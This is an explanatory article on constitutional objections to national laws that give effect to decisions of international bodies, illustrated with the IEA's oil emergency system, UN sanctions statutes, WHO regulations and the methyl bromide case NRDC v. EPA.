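# Constitutional objections to national laws that follow international bodies' decisions

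## What does it mean for a national law to follow an international body's decision?

An international body is an organization, council or meeting of parties that states set up by treaty and that can make decisions once the treaty is in force. Its decisions are mostly addressed to governments, but some countries have passed laws under which a body's decision changes what domestic companies or individuals must do. Such laws exist for the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates oil-importing countries in a supply crisis, the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions, and the World Health Organization (WHO). A body with power to halt the training of AI systems would also need such laws, because many AI developers are companies, and treaties ordinarily bind companies only through national law.

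Critics raise three constitutional objections to such laws: that the legislature has given away its power to make law, that the country has surrendered its final authority, and that the people who decide do not answer to the country's voters.

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, call the underlying arrangement an international delegation, in which two or more states grant a body the authority to make decisions or take actions. They distinguish this from a commitment, which is a promise by states to behave in a certain way. Suppose thirty states sign a treaty on an industrial solvent that poisons rivers. The treaty limits every factory to 100 units of discharge a year, obliges each state to enforce the limit, and creates a council of member states that may change it. The limit of 100 is a commitment, which every state saw before signing. The council's power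 to change the limit is a delegation. On 1 March the council votes to lower the limit to 80, with effect from 1 July.

### Binding the state and binding the people in it

International law determines whether the new limit binds a member state, while that state's constitution determines whether it also binds a factory owner there. From 1 July, each of the thirty members owes the others compliance with a limit of 80. A state whose factories go on discharging 100 is in breach, and it cannot use its own statutes as an excuse. Because constitutions differ, however, on 2 July a factory owner may already be legally required to cut her discharge in one country but not yet in another.

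In a dualist country, international law and domestic law are separate systems, and a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature acts. The United Kingdom is the standard example, and its Supreme Court explained the theory in *Miller* (2017), the case on whether ministers could start the country's withdrawal from the European Union without an act of Parliament. Ministers can make treaties without legislation, but they cannot change domestic law. Both rules can hold only if treaties bind the United Kingdom internationally but give nobody rights or duties in its courts. The court concluded that dualism exists to protect Parliament, not ministers. In the solvent example, a British factory may keep discharging whatever British law allows on and after 1 July, until Parliament or someone with its authority changes the rule, though the United Kingdom is in breach of international law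 in the meantime.

A monist country treats international law as part of its own law, without needing a statute to adopt it. The Dutch constitution, which the *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012) gives in English, is unusually explicit in covering the later decisions of international bodies as well as treaties. Under Article 93, resolutions of international institutions bind everyone once the government has published them, if their content is of a kind that can. Under Article 94, a conflicting Dutch statute does not apply. If the Dutch government publishes the council's decision on 15 July, Dutch factories must keep to 80 from that day, even if a Dutch statute still permits 100.

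The United States partly fits both descriptions, because its courts apply some treaties, called self-executing, directly and not others. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), a treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing and the United States ratified it on that basis. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that a self-executing treaty ranks with federal statutes, above state law and below the Constitution. Treaties that meet neither condition bind the country internationally, but American courts will not enforce them.

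If the solvent treaty is not self-executing, a factory in Ohio has no new duty on 1 July. If it is self-executing, a court could hold the factory to the treaty's own limit of 100. The council's new limit of 80 raises a harder question, because the Senate never saw that figure. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify a treaty, and it consented to a text that set the limit at 100 and gave the council power to change it. The factory would have to meet the new limit from 1 July without an act of Congress only if the treaty also gave the council's later decisions direct force in domestic law. *Medellin* concerned a later decision too, a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The justices held that the judgment created an international obligation for the United States but was not automatically domestic law.

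### Static and dynamic incorporation

If an international body's decision has no domestic force of its own, the legislature has to give it that force, and the wording of the statute determines who must obey and when. With static incorporation, a law adopts an international text as it stood on a fixed date, so later changes have no domestic effect. With dynamic incorporation, a law adopts a body's decisions as they are made, including future ones. A dynamic law may or may not include a domestic step, which is an act by a national official or legislature that comes between the body's decision and a duty on people at home.

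| Type of law | Possible wording | Effect of the council's vote on factories |
|---|---|---|
| Static | "No factory may exceed the limit in the treaty as it stood on 1 January 2025." | None. The limit stays at 100 until the legislature amends the statute. |
| Dynamic, no domestic step | "No factory may exceed the limit most recently set by the council." | Every factory must keep to 80 from 1 July. |
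| Dynamic, compulsory domestic step | "The minister shall by order apply each new limit set by the council." | Factories must keep to 80 from the date of the order, which the minister has no right to refuse. |
| Dynamic, discretionary domestic step | "The minister may by order apply a new limit set by the council." | Factories must keep to 80 only if the minister so decides, and from the date of the order. |

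The last of these may not count as incorporation, since the minister's judgment, not the council's, creates the duty. Legal disputes tend to concern the two middle rows.

Dynamic incorporation also occurs outside treaties. Dorf (2008), in *Dynamic Incorporation Of Foreign Law*, uses the term for any case in which one polity's law changes automatically when another's does. He finds the practice widespread because it spares governments the work of legislating again and helps them solve problems that none can solve alone. Larkin (2015), in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*, discusses the Lacey Act, a US statute that penalizes trade in wildlife and plants taken in violation of foreign law. The changing rules in that case come from other countries' legislatures and agencies, and no international body is involved.

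The largest working example of a national law that follows international bodies' decisions was the United Kingdom's European Communities Act 1972, which gave domestic force to European law, including law that the European institutions had yet to write. EU regulations took effect without further legislation, as in the second row of the table. Directives, which set a result and leave each state to reach it, generally had to be implemented in domestic law, and the Act let ministers do this by secondary legislation. In *Miller*, the UK Supreme Court described the European institutions as the realistic source of these rules, able to make law "without the specific sanction of any UK institution" and, in many fields, to do so by majority vote without needing British approval. Yet the United Kingdom remained a dualist country throughout. Parliament had used an ordinary statute, which it could repeal,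 to do for European law roughly what the Dutch constitution does for international decisions in general.

### Four features that matter to the objections

Two laws that both use dynamic incorporation can delegate very different amounts of power. Bradley and Kelley measure the extent of a delegation by its legal effect and by the international body's independence from the states that created it. Their measure of independence includes control over the body's money and staff, but the constitutional objections depend mainly on voting, precision, the domestic step needed to give a decision effect, and a state's means of exit.

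Voting rules determine whether a state can be bound by a decision it opposed. If the solvent council acts by consensus, every government that must enforce the 80 has accepted it. If a two-thirds vote is enough, ten of the thirty members may have voted no. The conference of parties that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention uses the two-thirds rule for matters of substance, and some amendments to the rules of the International Monetary Fund take effect over objections once members with 85 percent of the voting power agree. Other treaties use tacit acceptance, which binds every member that does not reject a change by a deadline. A veto protects a state from unwelcome decisions, but Bradley and Kelley point out that even the Security Council's five veto-holders have delegated some authority. Certain uses of force are lawful only if the Council authorizes them, and no member can give that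 authorization alone.

Precise wording in a treaty limits what the voters on the body may decide. If a treaty requires the solvent council to set the highest limit that keeps river concentrations below a stated figure, the council's work is largely measurement. If the treaty requires only "an appropriate limit", the council makes the policy choice. The Security Council's powers are extensive partly because their trigger, a "threat to the peace", is broad and vague. But a precise grant of authority can still be a large one if the subject is grave enough. Bradley and Kelley rate the International Criminal Court's authority as a high level of delegation, although it is fairly precise.

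The domestic step can be a formality or a real decision. Publication in an official gazette is nearly a formality. An order that a minister must sign is only slightly more than that, although the public can see who signed it and when. A minister with discretion can refuse, and a legislature that must vote can refuse more publicly. Members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, must submit each convention it adopts to their national authorities for legislation or other action. This gives the ILO some control over what national legislatures discuss, but legislators still decide how to vote. An international body has much more control when its decisions take effect without a domestic step, because national courts and inspectors then enforce them.

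A state may be able to escape an international body's decisions by withdrawing from the treaty or by overriding them in domestic law. Withdrawal can be quick or take years, and sometimes the state must give up other things it values. In 2005, the United States left the optional protocol that sent disputes about consular rights to the International Court of Justice, which was fairly easy because the protocol stood alone. Bradley and Kelley observe that leaving the euro would be harder because the currency is embedded in the EU's whole monetary policy. A legislature may also be able to override a decision while the state remains a member. Congress can override a treaty as a matter of US law, according to *International Agreements and U.S. Law* by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), but the country is then in breach of its obligation to its treaty partners. An American statute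 restoring the 100-unit limit would therefore free the Ohio factory from the body's decision but leave the United States answerable to the other twenty-nine members.

### The three objections

The lawmaking objection is that a constitution gives the legislature the power to write rules, so a statute that only requires "whatever the council decides" lets the council write the rule without having that power. Zaring's *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* quotes the legal scholar Julian Ku on how this differs from giving power to a domestic agency: international organizations are largely independent of the other means by which the federal government controls those who act for it.

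The sovereignty objection is that a country that cannot refuse a decision, or reverse it later, no longer governs itself on that subject, whichever of its institutions agreed to the arrangement. For Dorf, adopting another polity's law comes closer to ceding sovereignty as the legal and practical barriers to revoking it rise. Critics often merge this objection with the lawmaking one. Hathaway (2008) finds that the scholars some call the "New Sovereigntists" share a single theme, which is that international law gives too much power to foreign states and organizations and takes it from domestic lawmakers.

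The accountability objection concerns the distance between voters and the person who makes the decision. Citizens elect a legislature, which empowers an executive, which sends a delegate to a council, which may hand the work to a committee or a secretariat. According to the objection, no voter in the affected country can remove the person who chose 80 over 100, and perhaps none could even name that person.

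A law can be open to one of these objections and not the others. For example, a country's constitution might forbid its legislature to give away lawmaking power, while one of its statutes automatically adopts the council's latest limit. The council acts only by unanimity, the country's elected environment minister casts its vote in public, and the legislature can repeal the statute and leave the treaty within a month. Voters know whom to blame and the country can reverse course, but the legislature never passed the figure of 80, so only the lawmaking objection applies.

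Suppose instead that citizens amend their constitution to transfer solvent regulation to an international assembly elected by the citizens of all member countries, under a treaty that forbids withdrawal. The transfer is constitutional and the decision-makers face elections, but the country has lost the power to take back control of solvent regulation. Several European countries have amended their constitutions to accommodate EU membership, though none gave up the right to leave.

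The accountability objection can also apply on its own. Suppose a parliament may lawfully delegate any power and repeal any statute it passes. It could let five chemists who serve long terms and deliberate in private set the limit. This would be constitutional, and parliament could still reverse it, but a factory worker who lost her job because the chemists set the limit at 80 would have no vote on any of them.

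All three objections concern who decides. They differ from objections to what a rule requires, such as a claim that it violates free speech or takes property without compensation. If the solvent council forbade factory owners to criticize the limit in public, an American owner could challenge the ban as a violation of free speech, and her case would be just as good if Congress had written the ban. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, cites *Reid v. Covert* (1957) for the rule that neither a statute nor a treaty can override specific constitutional guarantees. A workable test for telling the two kinds of objection apart is whether the objection would still apply if the national legislature had enacted the identical rule on the same day by an ordinary vote. A complaint about speech or property would still apply, but the three objections would not. An owner could raise any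 of the three against the council's version even if she thought 80 units was the right limit.

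## How do existing laws tie national duties to the IEA, the Security Council and the WHO?

The IEA, the Security Council and the WHO all address governments, though critics sometimes write as if these bodies could give orders to people inside member countries. Under the American, British and New Zealand laws that turn their decisions into duties for oil companies, banks or travelers, an official nearly always has to act first.

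### The International Energy Agency

Oil-importing countries created the IEA in 1974, after Arab producers embargoed the United States and several of its allies. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (as amended in February 2022, published on Latvia's official legislation site, Likumi.lv), requires members to hold emergency reserves, now equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and to keep a program ready for cutting their oil consumption at short notice.

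Article 13, the main trigger, applies when the members as a group lose, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of their normal daily consumption. Each country must then cut its own consumption by 7 percent, and the members must share the oil that remains. If the loss reaches 12 percent, Article 14 raises the required cut to 10 percent. Article 17 covers a single country that loses more than 7 percent while the others do not. That country absorbs the first 7 percent, and the others make up the rest.

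A formula determines how much oil each member must supply to the others or can claim from them. Suppose the group normally consumes 1,000 units of oil a day and loses 80. After the 7 percent cut, it may consume 930 units but has only 920, so members must draw the missing 10 from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves each is committed to hold. A country that normally consumes 100 units and has a tenth of the group's reserve commitment may consume 93 and must draw 1 from its reserves. The treaty entitles it to the other 92 from production and imports. If it has 97, it must supply 5 to other members, and if it has 85, it can claim 7 from them. Private companies own much of this oil, so a government that must supply 5 units needs some legal power over the companies that hold them.

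After consulting oil companies, the IEA's staff, called the Secretariat, must make a finding under Article 19 when a loss of the required size has occurred or can reasonably be expected. A committee of senior government representatives then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, on which every member government sits, has 48 hours after that to meet and a final 48 to decide. Unless the Board votes by special majority to stop the measures, limit them or change the timetable, they count as confirmed, and members must carry them out within 15 days. The steps from the finding to the cuts can take as little as a few days and at most about 23.

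The measures can take effect without a vote in favor. A member government can also ask the Secretariat for a finding. If the staff make none within 72 hours, the question can go to the Board, which can activate the measures by ordinary majority.

Each country's voting weight is the sum of a general weight, which is the same for everyone, and a weight based on oil consumption.

| Country | General weight | Consumption weight | Combined weight |
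|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Japan | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Germany | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| France | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Italy and the United Kingdom, each | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mexico, Spain and Sweden, each | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Eleven others, including Australia and South Korea, each | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Nine others, including Ireland and New Zealand, each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All thirty countries | 90 | 100 | 190 |

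To stop measures under Article 13 or 14, governments need 60 percent of the combined weight (114 of 190) and also 68 of the general weight, which takes 23 countries. Any eight countries, however small, can keep the measures in place by declining to vote against them. Stopping an allocation to a single country under Article 17 takes 27 countries. The United States has a combined weight of 45, so it cannot stop the measures alone. These figures predate Latvia's membership, and Norway takes part under a separate agreement, so the present thresholds may differ slightly.

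Article 19 of the treaty requires a special majority to prevent the activation of its emergency measures. The IEA's *Structure*, a page on its governance, instead gives activation as an example of a decision that needs unanimity. Article 22 does require all voting members to agree, but only when the Board adopts measures the treaty does not provide for.

Article 52 makes the Board's decisions binding on member countries, and Article 66 requires each country to take any measures needed to implement them, including legislation.

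#### The American statute

Congress enacted section 6271 of title 42 of the US Code in 1975. As reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §6271*, it provides that the president "may, by rule" require companies that produce, transport, refine, distribute or store petroleum to take the action he considers necessary to meet the country's obligations under the IEA treaty. The power covers only the sharing of oil between countries, so the president cannot use it to order Americans to use less oil.

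Activation of the treaty's allocation system by the IEA is one of several conditions for a US rule on international oil allocation. The version of the law in PocketLaw's *International oil allocations* also requires an "international energy supply emergency", which depends on a determination by the president, before any rule can take effect. Under the subsection reproduced in OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program*, the president must also find that the rule is required to fulfill US obligations, and send both the rule and the finding to Congress.

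Companies therefore have a duty under domestic law only if the president issues a rule, and he can decline to do so. A refinery in Texas doesn't have to ship oil abroad when the Governing Board's deadline passes. Without a rule it never has to, although the United States may then be in breach of the treaty. Congress also used the treaty to restrain the executive. Only the president may order companies to send oil abroad for the program, and only once the IEA's allocation system is running. The executive branch has already done much of the drafting for an emergency in a regulation it has held in reserve for decades, eCFR's *Standby Mandatory International Oil Allocation* (1979).

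#### New Zealand's statute

New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* gives effect to the treaty's emergency measures in stages. The governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, may proclaim a petroleum emergency if he or she considers that the treaty requires emergency measures. While the proclamation lasts, the government may make regulations to cut consumption or supply oil to other members, after the energy minister has consulted fuel producers and suppliers. The regulations may let the minister direct particular companies. A company that disobeys the regulations can be fined up to NZ$10,000.

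The Act uses the word "may" at each stage, and the House of Representatives can disallow both the proclamation and the regulations. But regulations made under the Act remain valid even if they conflict with other statutes. The Act also makes limited use of dynamic incorporation. It prints the treaty's text in a schedule but defines the treaty to include "any amendment", so a later change by the Governing Board can alter which obligations ministers may enforce, even if Parliament does not amend the Act.

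New Zealand's ministers may not need the 1976 Act. The public-law firm Franks Ogilvie, in its explainer *Fuel supply disruptions* (2026), expects the government to prefer the Petroleum Demand Restraint Act 1981, which gives broader powers and does not depend on any IEA obligation. The British equivalent of New Zealand's 1976 Act is section 3 of the *Energy Act 1976*. It allows an Order in Council, an order the monarch makes on ministers' advice, to make the government's full powers over fuel available when IEA obligations require them.

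#### The 2026 oil release

Governments disagreed about whether the largest collective action in the IEA's history was legally binding. The IEA (2026) announced on 11 March that its 32 members had unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, because war had cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. New Zealand's energy ministry, MBIE, told ministers in *Advice on New Zealand response to a proposed IEA collective action* (2026) that the treaty obliged the country to join once members had collectively decided to act. But the Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that the energy ministries of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania welcomed what they called a "voluntary" action.

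In either case, the release did not test the default rule in Article 19, because every government had agreed to the release. Governments also kept control over delivery. In MBIE's *Agreement to implement the International Energy Agency Collective Action* (2026), officials asked ministers to choose how to supply New Zealand's share of 1.577 million barrels. In October the Governing Board agreed to complete the release promptly but "in line with national circumstances", according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). The IEA had also recommended that members restrain demand, but Franks Ogilvie conclude that this advice was not binding.

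### The Security Council

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states "agree to accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council require measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations, transport and communications with a country. The Council has also used it to require states to freeze the assets of named people and companies. Before requiring such measures, the Council must determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

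A decision of this kind needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The other members of the UN have no vote on it and no procedure for opting out. The Council also makes recommendations, which do not bind anyone, so whether a paragraph of a resolution creates an obligation depends on its wording. A paragraph in which the Council "decides" that states shall freeze certain assets normally does, while one in which it "encourages" them to share information does not.

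#### The UN Participation Act

Congress passed the UN Participation Act in 1945 to prepare for Security Council decisions. Section 5, now 22 U.S.C. § 287c, applies whenever the Council calls on the United States to carry out measures decided under Article 41 of the UN Charter. Under the text of the *United Nations Participation Act* published by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers US sanctions, the president "may, to the extent necessary to apply such measures", investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications between a foreign country or its nationals and anyone subject to US jurisdiction. Willfully violating the president's orders under this section is a crime.

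The United Nations Participation Act has fewer conditions than the oil statute. The president need not send Congress a rule or a finding, and he may act notwithstanding any other law. He must still issue an order, and an American company can be prosecuted for violating that order, not the Security Council's decision itself. Presidents often cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in the same orders. That statute lets them impose sanctions without a Security Council decision.

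Sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, show how much the effect of Security Council decisions in the United States depended on domestic law. In the 1960s, the Council told every state to embargo trade with Southern Rhodesia's white-minority government, and President Johnson applied the embargo through executive orders. In 1971, Congress passed a law that reopened the American market to Rhodesian chromium, a metal used in making steel. For roughly five years, importers could buy it lawfully under US law despite the embargo.

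Congress reversed itself in March 1977 by amending section 5. The amendment let the government enforce its Rhodesia orders despite any other law. It also barred customs officers from releasing steel mill products containing chromium unless the importer had filed a certificate showing that none of the chromium was Rhodesian. The Treasury could reject a certificate it found inadequate. Congress thus changed importers' duties twice in the 1970s, neither time because of a change in the Council's decisions.

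#### The United Nations Act 1946

For decades, the United Kingdom carried out Security Council decisions mainly through the United Nations Act 1946. Section 1 applies when the Council calls on the British government under Article 41 of the UN Charter to apply measures that give effect to a Council decision. The monarch, acting on ministers' advice, "may by Order in Council make such provision as appears to Him necessary or ..." for applying those measures effectively. The order can create criminal offenses and provide for arrest, trial and punishment. Ministers must lay the order before Parliament after it is made, but the Act does not require a vote.

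Domestic action is again the executive's choice, and the executive has more room for judgment than under the American statute. "Expedient" covers more than "necessary", and the test is what appears necessary or expedient to the government. The UK Supreme Court limited the reach of those words in 2010.

An order can also be written so that later international decisions take effect without another order. The Al-Qaida and Taliban (United Nations Measures) Order 2006 applied its asset freeze to "any person designated by the Sanctions Committee", a committee of the Security Council's members. Once ministers had made the order, the committee could extend the freeze to another person by adding a name to its list. A British bank then had to freeze that person's account, although no British minister had made a decision about them.

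Parliament has since given this technique an explicit basis in the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, on which most British sanctions now rest. Under the Act, ministers may make regulations to comply with a UN obligation. If the obligation concerns people whom the Security Council or its committee has named, section 13 requires the regulations to cover them. Ministers make the regulations once, and the regulations then automatically cover people named later. A person on the list can ask the government to use its best endeavors to have the UN remove their name, but the minister cannot remove it unilaterally.

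Suppose the committee lists an arms dealer under a program that both Britain and the United States have implemented. Banks in London must freeze his accounts the same day, while banks in New York must do so only once the US government designates him itself, unless an existing American sanctions order already covers him.

### The World Health Organization

The WHO can make binding rules, but its emergency declarations are not binding. Article 21 of its Constitution lets the World Health Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, adopt regulations on five subjects: preventing the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic procedures, the safety and purity of medical products in international trade, and the advertising and labeling of those products. The Assembly can adopt these regulations by a simple majority, but it usually seeks consensus.

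Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, regulations take effect for a member after due notice unless it tells the director-general within the stated period that it rejects them or has reservations.

The WHO's most important regulations are the International Health Regulations of 2005, which require countries to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. The World Health Assembly amended them on 1 June 2024, and the director-general notified governments on 19 September. Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the amendments came into force two months later for those that had not. The United States rejected them the day before the deadline. Four countries, including New Zealand, had more time because they had earlier rejected an amendment that shortened the period for objecting.

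A country that accepts such a change may still have to alter its domestic law before hospitals or airlines have new duties. Under Article 59 of the regulations, a state that cannot adjust its laws and administration in time must tell the director-general what remains to be done, and generally has up to 12 more months to finish.

#### What a declared emergency does

The director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under Article 12, after consulting a committee of experts. Since the 2024 amendments, he can also declare the more serious "pandemic emergency". A declaration allows him to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travelers. Article 1 defines these as non-binding advice, and they expire after three months unless he renews them.

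Most of the binding duties in the International Health Regulations apply whether or not the WHO has declared an emergency. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may amount to an international emergency. If its health measures go beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupt travel or trade, it must give its scientific reasons. But the 2024 amendments also require states to help one another obtain medical products during a declared emergency, as far as their own laws and available resources allow.

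A WHO emergency declaration requires little of governments, as events in early 2020 showed. The WHO's director-general declared an emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January, and its expert committee did not recommend any restrictions on travel or trade. The next day, President Trump used American immigration law to bar most foreign nationals who had recently been in China from entering the United States. Many other governments closed their borders under their own laws in the following weeks.

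#### An American rule that refers to the WHO

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, gave WHO declarations a role in a 2017 quarantine rule. As issued, section 70.1 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a "public health emergency" in five alternative ways. One is an outbreak that the WHO's director-general has determined to be an international emergency, and another is an outbreak for which he has issued temporary or standing recommendations. The other three cover determinations by the CDC's director, declarations by the US health secretary, and outbreaks reported to the WHO as possible international emergencies.

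The definition matters most for people who have caught a disease but cannot yet pass it on. By statute, the CDC may detain such a person only if the disease would be likely to cause a public health emergency if it spread. A WHO declaration can help to meet that condition, but it does not put anyone in quarantine. The disease must also be on a list that the president sets by executive order, and the CDC must reasonably believe that the person is infected and is either about to cross state lines or likely to infect others who will. The agency must then decide to issue an order, and it could do so without a WHO declaration by relying on its own director's determination of an emergency.

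### From advisory to automatic

The IEA's emergency measures don't need an approving vote, but a US president must meet more conditions to enforce them than to enforce UN sanctions. The table is ordered from advice to decisions that create domestic duties without a further domestic act.

| Decision | Effect on governments | What must happen before people at home have a duty |
|---|---|---|
| WHO temporary recommendations | None is binding. | A government chooses to act under its own laws. |
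| IEA oil release of 2026 | Members agreed unanimously but disagreed about whether joining was an obligation. | Each government decides how to supply its share and whether to give companies orders. |
| WHO regulations | Binding on each member that does not reject them in time. | National authorities change domestic law where it falls short. |
| Security Council sanctions, under the UN Participation Act or the United Nations Act 1946 | Binding on all UN members. | The president may issue an order, or British ministers may secure an Order in Council. |
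| IEA emergency measures under Article 19 | Binding unless a special majority stops or changes them. | The US president may make a rule on sharing oil, or New Zealand's government may proclaim an emergency and make regulations. |
| New names on a UN sanctions list, under British regulations already in force | Binding on all UN members. | Nothing further. The freeze applies when the UN adds the name. |

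## Do an international body's decisions bind US courts when Congress has not clearly said so?

American courts have generally refused to enforce an international body's decisions unless a statute or the treaty itself clearly gives them domestic force. The oil and sanctions statutes are fairly clear, because they name the official who must act before a decision has that force. Other statutes require an agency to follow a treaty but do not make clear whether it must also follow the treaty members' later decisions. The leading case on such a statute is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (*NRDC v. EPA*), decided in 2006 by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to nationwide rules under the Clean Air Act.

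### The methyl bromide exemptions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members, called parties, to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of these chemicals is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1997, the parties agreed that by 2005 developed countries would stop producing and importing it for their own use. Many growers had no comparable substitute, so Article 2H(5) of the Protocol makes an exception "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" supplies for uses they agree are critical.

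In 2003, the United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 metric tons, covering sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November, but at a special meeting in March 2004 they accepted 8,942 metric tons of critical uses for 2005. Of that amount, 7,659 metric tons could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The decision added that each country "should ensure" that it applied criteria from 1997. Under those criteria, a country should allow new production only if users had taken every feasible step to reduce their need and existing stocks could not meet the need that remained.

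The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put both figures into a rule in December 2004. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the rule still broke the parties' decisions in three ways. EPA had not reduced the 7,659 tons to reflect what companies already held, although the record suggested that their stocks were at least as large as the year's critical uses. It let users with no critical need draw on those stocks. It also approved all 8,942 tons without asking again whether growers could manage with less. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed quantities and that the rest of the decisions was "hortatory", meaning it encouraged action but did not require it.

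The court at first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to NRDC's members was trivial. It changed its mind after EPA's expert explained that the risk should be measured over a lifetime, not year by year. EPA estimated that the rule gave each person a 1 in 129,000 chance of developing a nonfatal skin cancer. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule, which was enough to let the group sue.

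### The holding and the constitutional doubts

NRDC relied on the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA exempt critical uses only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". The Protocol allows only the exemptions that its parties decide to permit. NRDC therefore argued that the parties' decisions limited EPA's power and that a court should strike down a rule that went beyond them.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It held that the decisions were "side agreements" made after ratification and were not "law" within the meaning of the Act, so EPA's rule broke no domestic law even if it contradicted them.

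The judges found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that such decisions would bind domestic courts. They also did not think the decisions interpreted the treaty, because its text contained no conditions on critical uses to interpret. They considered Article 2H(5) an "agreement to agree", which courts usually do not enforce even in private contracts. The other countries had also not invoked the Protocol's noncompliance procedure against the United States when they met again to set exemptions for 2006. The court imagined a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fossil fuel. If the three countries' representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

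The court also had constitutional reasons to prefer this reading. If the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed the parties to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges thought either possibility raised serious constitutional questions, but they did not answer them. When a statute can plausibly be read in two ways, American courts try to choose the reading that avoids such questions. The holding in *NRDC v. EPA* therefore interprets only one statute and one treaty. Later courts may find the constitutional doubts persuasive, but the case does not establish that Congress lacks the power to give such decisions legal force. *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, published on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy soon after the ruling, made the same point, while arguing that delegating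 to a body outside US law is much more troubling than delegating to a domestic agency.

Judge Edwards, one of the three judges, wrote separately to stress that the holding was "precise and limited". He gave two reasons for the holding: the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts, and the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term in the Protocol. He did not list the constitutional doubts as a reason.

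Edwards also noted that the ruling did not cover cases in which a later agreement helps a court interpret unclear words in a treaty. In 1975, for example, another appeals court had to decide whether an airline was liable for passengers hurt in a terrorist attack while they waited to board. The treaty made airlines liable for injuries during "embarking", and the court looked to an agreement that the major airlines had made decades later to help interpret that word. Edwards also left open whether American courts must follow an international tribunal's judgment when the United States has agreed in advance to accept it.

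### Congress's instruction to follow the Protocol

Critics objected that the court had disregarded what Congress wrote. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that bars applying its ozone provisions in a way that abrogates the country's obligation "to implement fully" the Protocol. If the Act and the Protocol conflict, the stricter provision governs. The court cited this section and accepted that Congress had directed EPA to abide by the Protocol's terms, but concluded that the parties' later conditions were not among those terms. Cotter's argument is weaker where he relies on a clause making decisions "binding on all Parties", because that clause concerns decisions called adjustments, and NRDC and EPA agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments.

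Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the US delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings, criticized a different step in the court's reasoning. In "NRDC v. EPA", a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, he argued that the court had considered only two possibilities, that the parties' decisions were political commitments or that they were rules enforceable in American courts. A decision can also bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts. Hollis had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions had no legal force. He also thought the other countries' silence might mean they believed EPA had complied.

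The law professor John Knox replied that this third possibility was common in general but perhaps unavailable here. Congress had told EPA to stay consistent with the Protocol, so whatever the Protocol required of the United States might also limit EPA under domestic law.

Hollis feared that the ruling would also let EPA ignore the agreed quantities. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 2H(5). Suppose EPA had allowed 9,000 metric tons of new production instead of 7,659. If the parties' decision counted in an American court, EPA would have exceeded it by 1,341 tons. If the decision did not count, there would be no exemption, and the Protocol's ban would cover all 9,000 tons. The judges did not have to confront this problem because EPA had kept to the agreed figure. NRDC objected to the conditions attached to the figure, which the Protocol's own text did not address.

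### Dynamic and static wording in one statute

The Clean Air Act also shows that Congress can be much more explicit. The parties can adjust the timetable for chemicals the Protocol already covers without ratification by each country. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021), the Act defines the Protocol to include these adjustments. This dynamic incorporation has a compulsory domestic step, since EPA must write stricter regulations if the parties speed up a phaseout.

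In October 1998, Congress took the opposite approach to methyl bromide, telling EPA to end production and imports on a schedule "not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. Yet the same law created the exemption for critical uses, which must be consistent with the Protocol, but not with the Protocol as of a particular date.

| Subject | Rule in the Clean Air Act | Effect of a later decision by the parties |
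|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "the Protocol" | It includes adjustments, and amendments that have entered into force. | A new adjustment becomes part of the Protocol for the purposes of the Act. |
| Phaseouts in general | EPA must adopt a stricter schedule if the Protocol is modified to include one. | EPA has to write new regulations, after public comment. |
| Methyl bromide phaseout | EPA must follow the schedule in effect on 21 October 1998 and may not be stricter. | None, if the parties bring the deadline forward. |
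| Critical uses of methyl bromide | EPA may grant exemptions "to the extent consistent with" the Protocol. | An adjustment would count. Under *NRDC v. EPA*, conditions in other decisions do not. |

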